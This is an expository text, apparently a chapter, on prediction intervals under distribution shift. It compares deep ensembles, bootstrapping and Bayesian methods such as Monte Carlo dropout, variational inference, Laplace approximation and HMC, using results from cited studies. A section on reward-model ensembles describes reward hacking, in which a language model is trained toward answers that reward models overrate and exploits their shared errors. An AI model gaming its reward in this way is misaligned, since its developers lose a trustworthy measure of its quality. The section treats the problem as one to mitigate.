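A shift may not make the errors larger. If a clinic's new patients resemble the old ones for whom predictions were most accurate, coverage rises. A model that has learned the true relation will also be right about inputs it has never seen, as when a straight line is fitted to a relation that is linear everywhere. Small shifts may also leave the errors almost unchanged. When Kompa and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 15 degrees, all seven methods they tested kept at least 95% coverage, and for most methods the average size of the prediction sets barely changed.

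An interval may also appear robust to shift because it was too wide to begin with. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, an interval of plus or minus 3 covers 99.7% of cases, even if its nominal level is 95%. The standard deviation can then grow to 1.5 before coverage drops to about 95%. Classifiers with high accuracy often have a similar margin, because a prediction set must contain at least one label, and one-label sets from a classifier that is right 99% of the time cover 99% of cases.

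To keep its coverage, a prediction interval has to widen in proportion to the errors. If the errors are normal with mean zero and their standard deviation doubles, a 95% interval has to double in length. If it grows by only half, its coverage falls to about 86%.

A margin and some growth in width can together limit the loss of coverage. Kompa and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images shifted sideways, with the pixels that left one edge reappearing at the other. An ensemble's prediction sets grew from 1.49 labels to an average of 1.92, and its coverage fell only from 99.2% to 98.1%. On MNIST digits shifted in the same way, stochastic variational inference, an approximate Bayesian method, enlarged its sets far more, from 1.5 labels to an average of 5.7 out of ten, but its average coverage was still only 75%.

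## The case for averaging independently trained or resampled networks

The standard deviation that a single network predicts does not account for the possibility that the network itself is wrong. One way to account for it is to train several networks for the same task, average their predictions and measure how much they differ. Such a group is called an ensemble, and each network is a member.

Supporters of this approach argue that training data determine a network's output only near the training points, where a wrong output would raise the loss. Elsewhere, the output depends largely on chance aspects of training, such as the random starting weights. Separately trained networks should therefore agree near the data and disagree far from it, so an interval that accounts for their disagreement should widen on unfamiliar inputs. This requires no labels from the new distribution and no assumption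 about the kind of shift. *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) states the same expectation for molecular models, which should converge to similar values near known molecules and depend more on their starting weights where the data are sparse.

### The deep ensemble algorithm

Most later work uses the recipe that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed:

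1. Choose a network that outputs a whole distribution: a mean and a variance for regression, or a probability for each label for classification.
2. Make $M$ copies with different random starting weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Train each copy separately on the entire training set, presented in a different random order.
4. Average the $M$ predicted distributions.

The training loss must be a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the predicted distribution equals the true one. For regression, the loss for one example is

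$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

plus a constant. The second term is large if the network makes a big error while predicting a small variance, and the first term stops it from predicting a huge variance everywhere. The original recipe also included adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs altered slightly in a direction that raises the loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues made this step optional, and it did not significantly help on their regression benchmarks.

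They first tried the method on 20 points from the curve $y = x^3$ with added noise. Averaging five networks gave better predictions than using a single network, especially farther from the training points.

### Noise plus disagreement

To combine the members of a regression ensemble, imagine picking one at random and drawing an answer from its normal distribution. The average answer is $\mu_*(x)$, the mean of the members' predictions $\mu_m(x)$. The variance is the average squared answer minus the square of the average answer:

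$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\bigr) - \mu_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{average predicted noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \mu_*)^2}_{\text{variance between members}}.$$

The 95% interval is then $\mu_* \pm 1.96\,\sigma_*$, if one treats the mixture as a single normal distribution, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do.

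Suppose three networks predict how much a drug will lower two patients' blood pressure. Each network predicts a noise standard deviation of 2 mmHg for both patients.

| | Familiar kind of patient | Unfamiliar kind of patient |
|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions (mmHg) | 11.8, 12.0, 12.2 | 8, 12, 16 |
| Average predicted noise variance | 4 | 4 |
| Variance between members | 0.03 | 10.67 |
| 95% interval | 8.1 to 15.9 | 4.5 to 19.5 |
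| Interval from disagreement alone | 11.7 to 12.3 | 5.6 to 18.4 |

Both patients have the same average prediction and the same predicted noise, but the interval for the second is almost twice as wide.

In classification, averaging the probabilities has a similar effect. Suppose three classifiers receive an odd photograph. The first gives truck 0.97, ship 0.02 and car 0.01, the second gives ship 0.97, truck 0.02 and car 0.01, and the third gives truck 0.90, car 0.09 and ship 0.01. The 95% sets of the first two are {truck} and {ship}, which contradict each other. The averages are 0.63 for truck, 0.33 for ship and 0.04 for car, so the ensemble's set is {truck, ship}. If all three had given truck 0.97, the ensemble's set would have been {truck}, even if the photograph showed something else.

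### An interval from disagreement alone

A common mistake is to train networks that predict only a mean and build the interval from the variance between their predictions, which omits the noise. For the familiar patient in the table, this gives an interval from 11.7 to 12.3 mmHg. If the true average effect is 12 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, this "95%" interval contains the observed value only about 13% of the time, even though the ensemble predicts the mean correctly and no shift has occurred.

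Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found the same failure on Year Prediction MSD, a public regression dataset. They trained five networks to minimize squared error and used the variance between their predictions to build 80% intervals, which contained only 20% of the test answers. Networks that also learned the noise variance were well calibrated on the same data.

They also compared negative log-likelihoods, which are high when a model gives the true answer a low probability density. On Boston house prices, five networks that predicted only a mean scored 17.3, and ten scored 10.6. A single network that also predicted the noise variance scored 2.55, and five such networks scored 2.41, so learning the noise helped far more than adding networks. On data about a naval propulsion plant, where prediction errors were close to zero, measuring uncertainty only by the networks' disagreement worked just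 as well, as expected when there is hardly any noise to omit.

The mistake persists partly because disagreement between networks can give a confidence band for the average answer at each input, which is narrower than an interval for the next individual answer. Hirschfeld and colleagues used only the variance between 16 networks as their ensemble's uncertainty, and found that it consistently underestimated the errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests an ensemble of this kind as a fast substitute for engineering simulations, warns against treating the ensemble's spread as total uncertainty or as a calibrated interval.

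### Resampling the training data

A deep ensemble does not measure how its predictions would change with another training sample. The bootstrap imitates such samples by drawing $N$ examples with replacement from the $N$ available, training a network on the result, and repeating the procedure for each member. (The jackknife+, which instead leaves out parts of the data in turn, belongs with conformal methods because it guarantees a level of coverage.)

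Some models, such as a straight line fitted by least squares, need resampling because random starts alone produce no disagreement. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that, in linear regression, an infinite ensemble with suitable resampling noise and random penalties reproduces the exact Bayesian uncertainty.

Neural networks have many different minima, so random starts already make them differ, and resampling has a price. The chance that a given example is missing from all $N$ draws is

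$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37,$$

so a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. From a training set of 50,000 images, each member would learn from about 31,600. In the experiments of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, resampling made the ensemble worse, which is why their recipe gives every member all the data.

Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, tested whether bootstrapped ensembles fail to beat simpler baselines because resampling leaves out some training examples. Even after they adjusted for the number of distinct examples, the bootstrapped networks had no advantage over those baselines.

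Dwaracherla and colleagues object that this study used small ensembles and problems with little noise, and scored predictions one at a time. A model can also make joint predictions about several cases. It may give each of two similar molecules an even chance of being toxic, but rule out that only one is. Decisions made in sequence depend on such links, because testing one molecule then also shows whether the other is toxic. On artificial problems, they found that ensembles were no better than one network at predicting single cases, but considerably better at joint predictions. Most of that gain came from random prior functions, which are networks with fixed random weights whose output is added to each ensemble member's output.

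Resampling helped when labels were noisier for some inputs than for others. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it gave no advantage over well-tuned prior functions, and keeping each image with a probability of 0.5 made single predictions worse. Dwaracherla and colleagues then gave wrong labels to a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes. In an ensemble of ten networks, resampling that kept each image with a probability of 0.9 improved even the single predictions.

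The coverage of an ordinary prediction interval depends only on individual predictions, so the finding of Nixon and colleagues still applies to coverage on clean image data, except where the noise varies strongly. The evidence on molecules is harder to interpret. Hirschfeld and colleagues trained 16 networks, each on a random quarter of the data. The disagreement among these networks underestimated the errors by less than the disagreement among 16 networks trained on all the data. Training on a quarter of the data makes networks differ more, so some of the improvement may come from the networks being weaker.

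### Cheaper substitutes for the bootstrap

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, avoid losing training examples by using a parametric bootstrap, which keeps the inputs and simulates new target values from the fitted model. They say the method adds little computation to deep ensembles and accounts for the limited size of the training set, and they report that it improves on standard deep ensembles in regression.

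Shin, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bootstrapper*, give each training example a random positive weight instead of including or excluding it. They train a single network rather than a new one for every set of weights. The network multiplies the features in its last layer by random numbers, and the same numbers weight groups of training examples in the loss, so the network learns how its predictions should change with the weights. Making a prediction requires computing the features once and then drawing as many random numbers as needed.

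In image classification, this method trained at least nine times faster than a deep ensemble of five networks, with broadly comparable calibration. In a simulated regression, its 95% confidence band contained the true function almost 95% of the time, about as often as the band from a standard bootstrap of 1,000 networks. Because the band covers only the function, a prediction interval for new observations would also need to include the noise.

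Resampled predictions cannot reveal feature collapse under a shift, because they all use the same features. Separately trained networks might learn different features.

### How much uncertainty comes from random starts

To separate the effect of random starts from that of resampling, Jain and Bates trained an ensemble on each of many weighted versions of each task's training set. For CIFAR-10, they trained 25 ensembles of 25 networks. They then compared the disagreement between ensembles with the disagreement within them.

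On CIFAR-10, the uncertainty due to resampling was about 0.11 times as large as the uncertainty due to random starts. The ratio was 0.30 on ImageNet, 0.37 on a collection of news articles and 0.66 on a set of 900 images of skin lesions. A deep ensemble would therefore miss roughly a tenth of the combined uncertainty on CIFAR-10 but about two fifths on the skin lesions. When a dataset is small, the result depends more on which examples happen to be in it. The networks for skin lesions and news articles were also built on pretrained networks, which left less for random starts to vary.

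Ordinary deep ensembles captured the random-start part well. Their estimates were 84% to 98% as large as the bootstrap's estimates of that part and ranked test cases in nearly the same order. Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may therefore reduce uncertainty more effectively than more data. Their suggestion concerns variance on ordinary test data. Adding members would not reduce bias.

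### Costs and diminishing returns

An ensemble of $M$ networks requires training and storing $M$ models and making $M$ predictions for every case. Running the members in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the total computation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists these demands and still puts deep ensembles in the top group for calibration and for recognizing OOD inputs. The same resources could instead go to one larger network, which often performs about as well.

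The first few networks bring most of the benefit. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the error rate from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The negative log-likelihood fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then to 0.789, so adding four networks gave 88% of the improvement from adding nine.

This pattern follows from the correlation between the members' errors. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

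$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{M} + \frac{M-1}{M}\rho\right).$$

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of independent members, $M / (1 + (M-1)\rho)$. With a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and ten to 1.8, and the effective number never exceeds 2, however many members are added.

Five members may be enough for a good average but too few for a reliable measure of disagreement. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, a variance estimated from five of them has a standard error of about 71% of its true value. The standard error falls to 47% with ten members and 29% with 25. Some intervals from a small ensemble will therefore be much too narrow because the members' predictions happened to be close together. Dividing by $M$ in the variance formula also makes the variance estimate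 too small on average, by a fifth with five members.

### Errors that all members share

The main objection to ensembles is that networks with the same architecture and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that the error of each member is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_m$, all independent with mean zero. Afrin and Shihab show that

$$\text{variance of the average's error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{M},$$

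$$\text{expected variance between members} = \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Averaging the networks mostly removes their individual errors but leaves the error they share. The disagreement among the networks depends only on the individual errors, so it gives no information about the shared error.

An example with five members and noise-free answers shows the effect on coverage. Each member's error is normal with standard deviation 1, and the interval uses the expected variance between members.

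| Correlation between errors | Actual standard deviation of the average's error | Standard deviation estimated from disagreement | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 99.99% |
| 0.375 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 44% |

When the members' errors are independent, the interval is too wide, because disagreement between members reflects the error of a single member, which is larger than the error of their average. The extra width covers a moderate amount of shared error, but at a correlation of 0.9 the interval misses more than half of the answers. Noise in the answers would reduce this effect if the members also predicted the amount of noise correctly, because more of the width would then be correct.

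No analysis of the members' outputs can measure the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the outputs unchanged. Detecting a shared error therefore requires either outside information, such as labels from the new distribution, or an assumption about the errors.

Real networks share errors. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then tested it on letters. Its members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like the digit 1.

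Hirschfeld and colleagues included a dataset whose target property is computed from each molecule by a simple formula. The answers have no noise, so a failure to account for noise cannot explain miscalibration on this dataset. They compared random test sets with one made up of molecules whose core structures were rarer in the training data. For six methods, including ensembles, miscalibration was several times higher on the rarer structures than on any random test set.

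Ensemble members can be too similar even without a distribution shift. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied graph neural networks, which combine information from neighbouring points in data such as molecules and road maps. They report that ensembles in computer vision typically assign about 20% more likelihood to the test answers than a single network. On their graph data, ensembles of five gained less than 1% in classification and usually about 5% in regression, mostly because the averaged predictions were more accurate, not because the uncertainty estimates were better.

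Vieira and colleagues found that separately trained graph networks converged to very similar predictions. They attribute this to the way the networks repeatedly combine information from neighbouring nodes, which smooths away differences. Ensembles of ten gave virtually the same results, and the gains were just as small or smaller under covariate shift. In predicting traffic speeds, the ensemble had a worse negative log-likelihood (2.39) than a constant normal distribution that ignored the input (1.37), although its average predictions were more accurate. Results from vision therefore do not guarantee that random starts will produce useful disagreement outside vision.

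### Ensembles of reward models

Shared errors matter particularly for reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. Developers train the language model to earn high scores. This training itself causes a distribution shift, because it moves the language model towards any answers that the reward model scores too highly, a problem known as reward hacking.

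An ensemble of reward models makes one model's mistake harder to exploit. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes combining the scores by taking their mean, taking the lowest, or adjusting for disagreement. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds the reward's uncertainty directly into the language model's training. Penalizing disagreement is like using the lower end of a prediction interval instead of its centre, so it helps only if the interval widens where the scores are wrong.

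Averaging works to the extent that the errors are independent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a language model trained on the average of $n$ reward models approaches the best achievable at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the reward models have no common bias. If they do, which is likely when they come from the same base model, the language model converges at the same rate to one trained on the biased reward.

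The error left after averaging does more harm when a system searches over many answers. Afrin and Shihab consider a system that generates $K$ answers and selects the one with the highest average score. If the error in that average has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the system overstates the selected answer's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ in expectation, ignoring errors that are the same for all answers to a prompt. This bound is about 3 standard deviations for 100 answers and 4.3 for 10,000. Adding networks to the average reduces $v$, but not below the variance of the error the networks share.

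Greater variety among the members helps somewhat. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier experiments in which ensembles worked better when their members differed before reward-model training, not just during it, though all the members still shared some errors. They also cite an experiment in which the estimated epistemic uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their actual error.

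### Training members to disagree away from the data

If random starts produce too little disagreement, one can try training the networks to disagree, but doing so on every input is risky. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* finds, across nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers, that methods that trade accuracy for diversity help small networks but harm the large ones common in practice. If five networks all give the right label a probability close to 1, the only way to make them differ is to lower that probability in some of them.

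Newer methods therefore try to create disagreement only on unfamiliar inputs. The random prior functions of Dwaracherla and colleagues can do this in principle, because training cancels each member's random function near the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. How well this works depends on whether the random functions suit the task. They hardly helped in the CIFAR-10 experiment with wrong labels.

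*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of its satellite and aerial training images at random, then trains several output layers to predict the right label on the clean images and to disagree on the blurred ones. The blurred images stand in for unfamiliar inputs, so the method has the same limitation as a temperature fitted on artificially distorted images. It also teaches the output layers to disagree about blurred images that they might have classified correctly.

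Deep anti-regularized ensembles, or DARE, need no artificial examples. As *probly* (2026) explains, their loss rewards large weights as long as the members still perform well on the training data. Weights that the data do not constrain grow, and predictions on OOD inputs collapse. This makes such inputs easier to detect, but how much the members disagree depends on how large the weights have become, and the loss does not tie that disagreement to the size of the error. An interval built from the disagreement could be far too wide or still too narrow, so DARE is better suited to flagging inputs for a person to check than to setting a 95% interval.

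## The case for Bayesian inference over a network's weights

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of a few networks equally, and which networks it contains depends partly on chance. Bayesian inference instead averages the predictions from every possible setting of the weights, counting each in proportion to how plausible it is given the training data.

A large network can fit its training data with many different settings of its weights, and the data don't justify choosing just one. The predictions from these settings, like those of an ensemble's members, agree near the training data but can differ widely elsewhere, so averaging over all of them gives a less certain prediction where data are absent. In Bayesian inference this effect follows from the rules of probability, whereas an ensemble relies on random starting weights to produce it.

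### The Bayesian model average

Bayesian inference starts from a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ that one chooses before training. The usual choice is an independent normal distribution with mean zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the answers in the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior,

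$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})},$$

which is high for settings that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. The prediction for a new input $x$ is the Bayesian model average:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

Suppose only three settings of a network's weights fit a set of photographs, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For an unusual new photograph, they give the label "truck" probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.05. The average, weighted by the posterior, is 0.685. The most plausible network would return the 95% set {truck}, but a 95% set based on the average needs at least one more label.

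In principle, the average also comes with a coverage guarantee. Let $C(x)$ be an interval that holds 95% of the averaged probability. If the true relation were itself a random draw from the prior, and the noise were as assumed, then

$$P\{Y \in C(x) \mid \mathcal{D}\} = 0.95 \quad \text{for every } \mathcal{D} \text{ and every } x.$$

The guarantee holds for any input, even one far from the training data, as long as the relation between inputs and answers has not changed. This does not contradict the theorem that useful intervals cannot have conditional coverage for every distribution, because the probability here averages over all the relations the prior could produce. If the real relation is unlike a draw from the prior, the guarantee does not hold. For example, a Bayesian who allowed only straight lines would do no better at $x = 2$ than the analyst who fitted a line to $x^2$.

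Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, included a small regression test in which the assumption held. They used a random network to generate 120 points in three separate stretches of the input range. They then applied Bayesian inference with the same architecture and used the distribution of the true weights as the prior, although a correct prior is not available in real problems. Uncertainty was low near the points and high between and beyond them, and the true function stayed within three standard deviations of the average prediction.

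For a real network, the integral has no closed formula. One approximates it by averaging over $S$ sampled settings:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, w_1) + p(y \mid x, w_2) + \dots + p(y \mid x, w_S)}{S}.$$

The practical methods differ mainly in how they obtain the samples $w_s$.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at prediction time and treats the network used in each pass as a draw from the posterior. It needs only one training run, so it is one of the approximations that require the least compute.

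The spread of Monte Carlo dropout's predictions depends on the dropout rate and hardly at all on the amount of training data. Suppose a unit contributes $c$ to the output, dropout removes it with probability 0.1, and the network divides its contribution by 0.9 when it stays. The contribution then has mean $c$ and standard deviation $c/3$. If $c$ is the same, this standard deviation is the same after training on 100 cases or 100,000, whereas a real posterior would narrow with more data. The method also leaves out every solution that can't be produced by removing units from the one trained network.

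### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member $q$ of a simpler family of distributions. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr),$$

where the first term rewards fitting the data and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes distance from the prior. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe the common mean-field version, in which every weight has its own independent normal distribution. This makes the calculation manageable but leaves out all connections between weights.

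For example, suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and each weight has a normal prior with standard deviation 1. The two features are equal in all 100 training cases, both 1 in half of them and both −1 in the rest. The noise has standard deviation 1. These data determine the sum $w_1 + w_2$ fairly precisely but contain no information about the difference $w_1 - w_2$.

| New input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Prediction | Standard deviation, exact posterior | Standard deviation, mean-field |
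|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), familiar | $w_1 + w_2$ | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| (1, −1), unfamiliar | $w_1 - w_2$ | 1.41 | 0.14 |

Predictions from the exact posterior are far more uncertain for the unfamiliar input than for the familiar one, as expected from the Bayesian argument. Predictions from the mean-field approximation are equally uncertain for both. The approximation cannot represent a long, narrow ridge of plausible weights, so it shrinks to fit inside the ridge. Its predictions for the familiar input are slightly too uncertain, which agrees with earlier work cited by Cheng and colleagues, where mean-field methods sometimes overestimated predictive variance.

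### The Laplace approximation and last-layer versions

Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights looks for a single setting at which the posterior is highest, the maximum a posteriori or MAP solution. The Laplace approximation starts from this solution and places a normal distribution around it. The covariance is $H^{-1}$, where $H$ measures how sharply the negative log posterior curves in each direction, so flat directions receive a large variance. A common version also treats the network as linear in its weights near the solution, which gives its output the variance

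$$J(x)\,H^{-1}J(x)^{\top},$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. One can apply the method to a network that is already trained.

The Laplace approximation covers only one solution and treats the posterior around it as normal. *From Global to Local* (2025) argues that network posteriors are not made up of isolated normal peaks, because weights can often change a good deal without affecting the posterior density. For a million weights, $H$ has a trillion entries, so many applications keep only its diagonal. In the two-weight example, the full matrix would reproduce the exact posterior, but the diagonal gives 0.14 for both inputs, as the mean-field method does.

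Last-layer versions treat only the final layer as uncertain, which makes even computationally demanding methods practical. Kristiadi, Eschenhagen and Hennig (2022), in *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared 10,000 samples from a last-layer Laplace approximation with ten from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact method. The ten Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples had lower expected calibration error (3.4% against 10.5% on small pictures of clothing, and 4.2% against 4.9% on CIFAR-10), so the larger number of samples did not make up for the poorer approximation.

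Kristiadi and colleagues then refined the normal distribution with a short series of learned transformations. On CIFAR-10, five transformations lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.167 to 0.158, matching last-layer Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but a single network with temperature scaling did better, at 0.155. On CIFAR-100, last-layer Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better than temperature scaling, at 0.885 compared with 0.916. All these figures come from unshifted test images.

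Last-layer methods leave out any uncertainty about the features, so they cannot undo feature collapse.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or HMC, draws samples from the posterior itself. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape with height

$$U(w) = -\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) - \log p(w),$$

so that plausible settings lie in the valleys. Each sample takes three steps:

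1. Give the particle a random momentum $m$ from a standard normal distribution.
2. Let it slide across the landscape in many small steps of size $\Delta$. Each one changes $m$ by $-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w)$, moves $w$ by $\Delta m$, and changes $m$ by $-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w)$ again.
3. Compare the total energy $U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|m\|^2$ at the end with its value at the start. Accept the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{E_{\text{start}} - E_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise stay at the old one.

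The last step corrects the errors introduced by the finite step size. With enough samples, HMC covers the whole posterior, although it is impossible to prove from a finite run that no region was missed. Any fault in the prior or the likelihood also affects the results.

Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, because every small step requires a gradient over the entire training set. Stochastic-gradient samplers need much less because they use a small batch of data for each step and usually skip the acceptance test, but their samples no longer come from exactly the right distribution. The simplest of them, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), adds random noise to ordinary training steps.

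### HMC on clean and corrupted images

If the Bayesian argument is right, methods closer to the exact posterior should degrade less under a shift. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested this in April 2021 by running HMC on a 20-layer image classifier with 512 TPUs, Google's specialized chips for machine learning. They trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images and ran three separate chains, discarding the first 50 samples from each and keeping 240, for a total of 720 networks. Each sample took about 70,000 small steps and roughly an hour. The whole run used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data, about 2,400 times as much as the 50-network ensemble they compared it with.

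They then measured accuracy on the ordinary test images and on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over 16 types of corruption and all five intensities.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
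| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |

On clean images, HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood. On corrupted images it had the lowest accuracy, although its gap to the single network was well within the variation between runs. At high corruption intensities, the single network was clearly better. However, HMC distinguished CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers slightly better than the deep ensemble, so it was not weak on every kind of out-of-distribution test.

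Incomplete sampling is an unlikely explanation. The chains had not fully mixed in weight space, but by a standard diagnostic, 91% of the predicted probabilities varied almost no more between chains than within them. Among the samplers that need less computation than HMC, the one whose predictions most closely matched HMC's was also less accurate on corrupted images than plain SGLD (76.4% against 78.8%).

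All the networks were trained without data augmentation, the common practice of adding shifted or mirrored copies of the images, because it is hard to express in a likelihood. This makes them less accurate than most image classifiers, and the single network's accuracy of 83.4% is low for CIFAR-10.

Neither accuracy nor log-likelihood measures coverage. If the 720 sampled networks disagree about noisy images, the 95% prediction sets grow, so a classifier with 71% accuracy could still have 95% coverage. The log-likelihoods were low because the true labels often received little probability, but a label with a probability of 0.06 can still belong to a 95% set. Expected calibration error gave mixed results across the corruptions.

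### How an unused weight keeps its randomness

In June 2021, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues traced much of the problem to weights that the training data do not constrain (*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*). Their simplest example uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images whose corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero.

Take one such pixel, $x_i$, and the weight $w_{ij}$ that connects it to unit $j$ in the first layer. The pixel contributes $x_i w_{ij}$ to the unit, which is zero for every training image. The weight therefore never affects the fit, and the likelihood depends only on the other weights, $w_{\text{rest}}$. If the prior treats $w_{ij}$ as independent of the others, the posterior splits into two factors:

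$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(w_{\text{rest}} \mid \mathcal{D})\; p(w_{ij}).$$

The second factor is the prior. After training on 60,000 images, the posterior for this weight still equals the prior, so its value in every sampled network is a random draw from the prior.

This does no harm while the pixel stays black. If noise brightens it, each sampled network multiplies the pixel's value by its own random weight and passes the result to the first layer. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used a prior standard deviation of 0.1 on MNIST. With that prior, 100 corner pixels that rise to a value of 1 add a random amount with standard deviation 1 to every unit in the first layer.

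Averaging over many sampled networks does not cancel the disturbance as it would in a linear model, where positive and negative errors balance, because a ReLU unit sets negative inputs to 0. A unit whose input should be 0 therefore outputs 0.40 on average if its input varies around 0 with standard deviation 1. The later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training.

Ordinary training avoids this problem. Because the training data don't affect $w_{ij}$, the penalty on large weights shrinks it towards zero, and the trained network ignores the corner pixel, whatever its value. Without a penalty, $w_{ij}$ stays at its initial value, which is usually small. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used ordinary training with larger initial weights and no penalty, accuracy fell on most corruptions.

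### From black pixels to linear dependencies

The proof for black pixels also works for any combination of input features that is constant across the training data, such as $x_1 - x_2$ in the two-weight example. The posterior for the matching combination of weights equals the prior, while the MAP solution sets that combination to zero. In a convolutional layer, which applies one small filter to every part of an image, the result depends on whether such a combination exists within small patches.

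Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to MNIST images only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. HMC's accuracy dropped, while the ordinary network's barely changed. When the noise was added along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. The explanation also predicts which corruptions harm HMC. Noise disturbs every direction, but moving a digit sideways leaves the image patches mostly unchanged, and HMC copes well with that movement.

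HMC was more than five points more accurate than ordinary training of the same network on clean CIFAR-10 images, but under the most severe pixelation its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for ordinary training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also tested networks trained on MNIST on house-number digits from SVHN. Both datasets show the digits 0 to 9, so each SVHN image has a correct label among the network's classes, unlike in the CIFAR-10 to SVHN test. Bayesian convolutional networks scored almost 20 points lower than ordinarily trained ones, while fully connected networks performed about the same whichever method trained them. When CIFAR-10 networks were tested on STL-10, another photograph dataset with nine of the same classes, HMC did better than a single ordinary network but worse than a deep ensemble.

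Small datasets leave more directions unconstrained, so the same weakness should appear even without shift. With 50 MNIST training images, ordinary training reached 66.4% accuracy and HMC reached 53.4%. With 1,000 images, both reached about 90%.

### Why cruder methods escape

Most approximations are more robust than HMC because they leave out parts of the posterior that HMC samples. A deep ensemble averages solutions whose unused weights are small, and Monte Carlo dropout randomly removes units from one such solution. Mean-field variational inference cannot represent the long ridge in the two-weight example, so it never samples the large values of $w_1 - w_2$ that would disturb a prediction at $(1, -1)$.

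A single black pixel is an exception because its weight is independent of the others, so the mean-field method can match the prior exactly and has the same problem as HMC. On MNIST digits with heavy noise, a fully connected network reached 70.6% accuracy with ordinary training, 62.5% with mean-field inference and 43.2% with HMC. On brightened digits, mean-field inference did best, with 68.9%, compared with 50.6% for ordinary training and 22.3% for HMC.

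Success on corrupted images is therefore poor evidence that a method approximates the posterior well. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that such success may even be a sign of a poor approximation.

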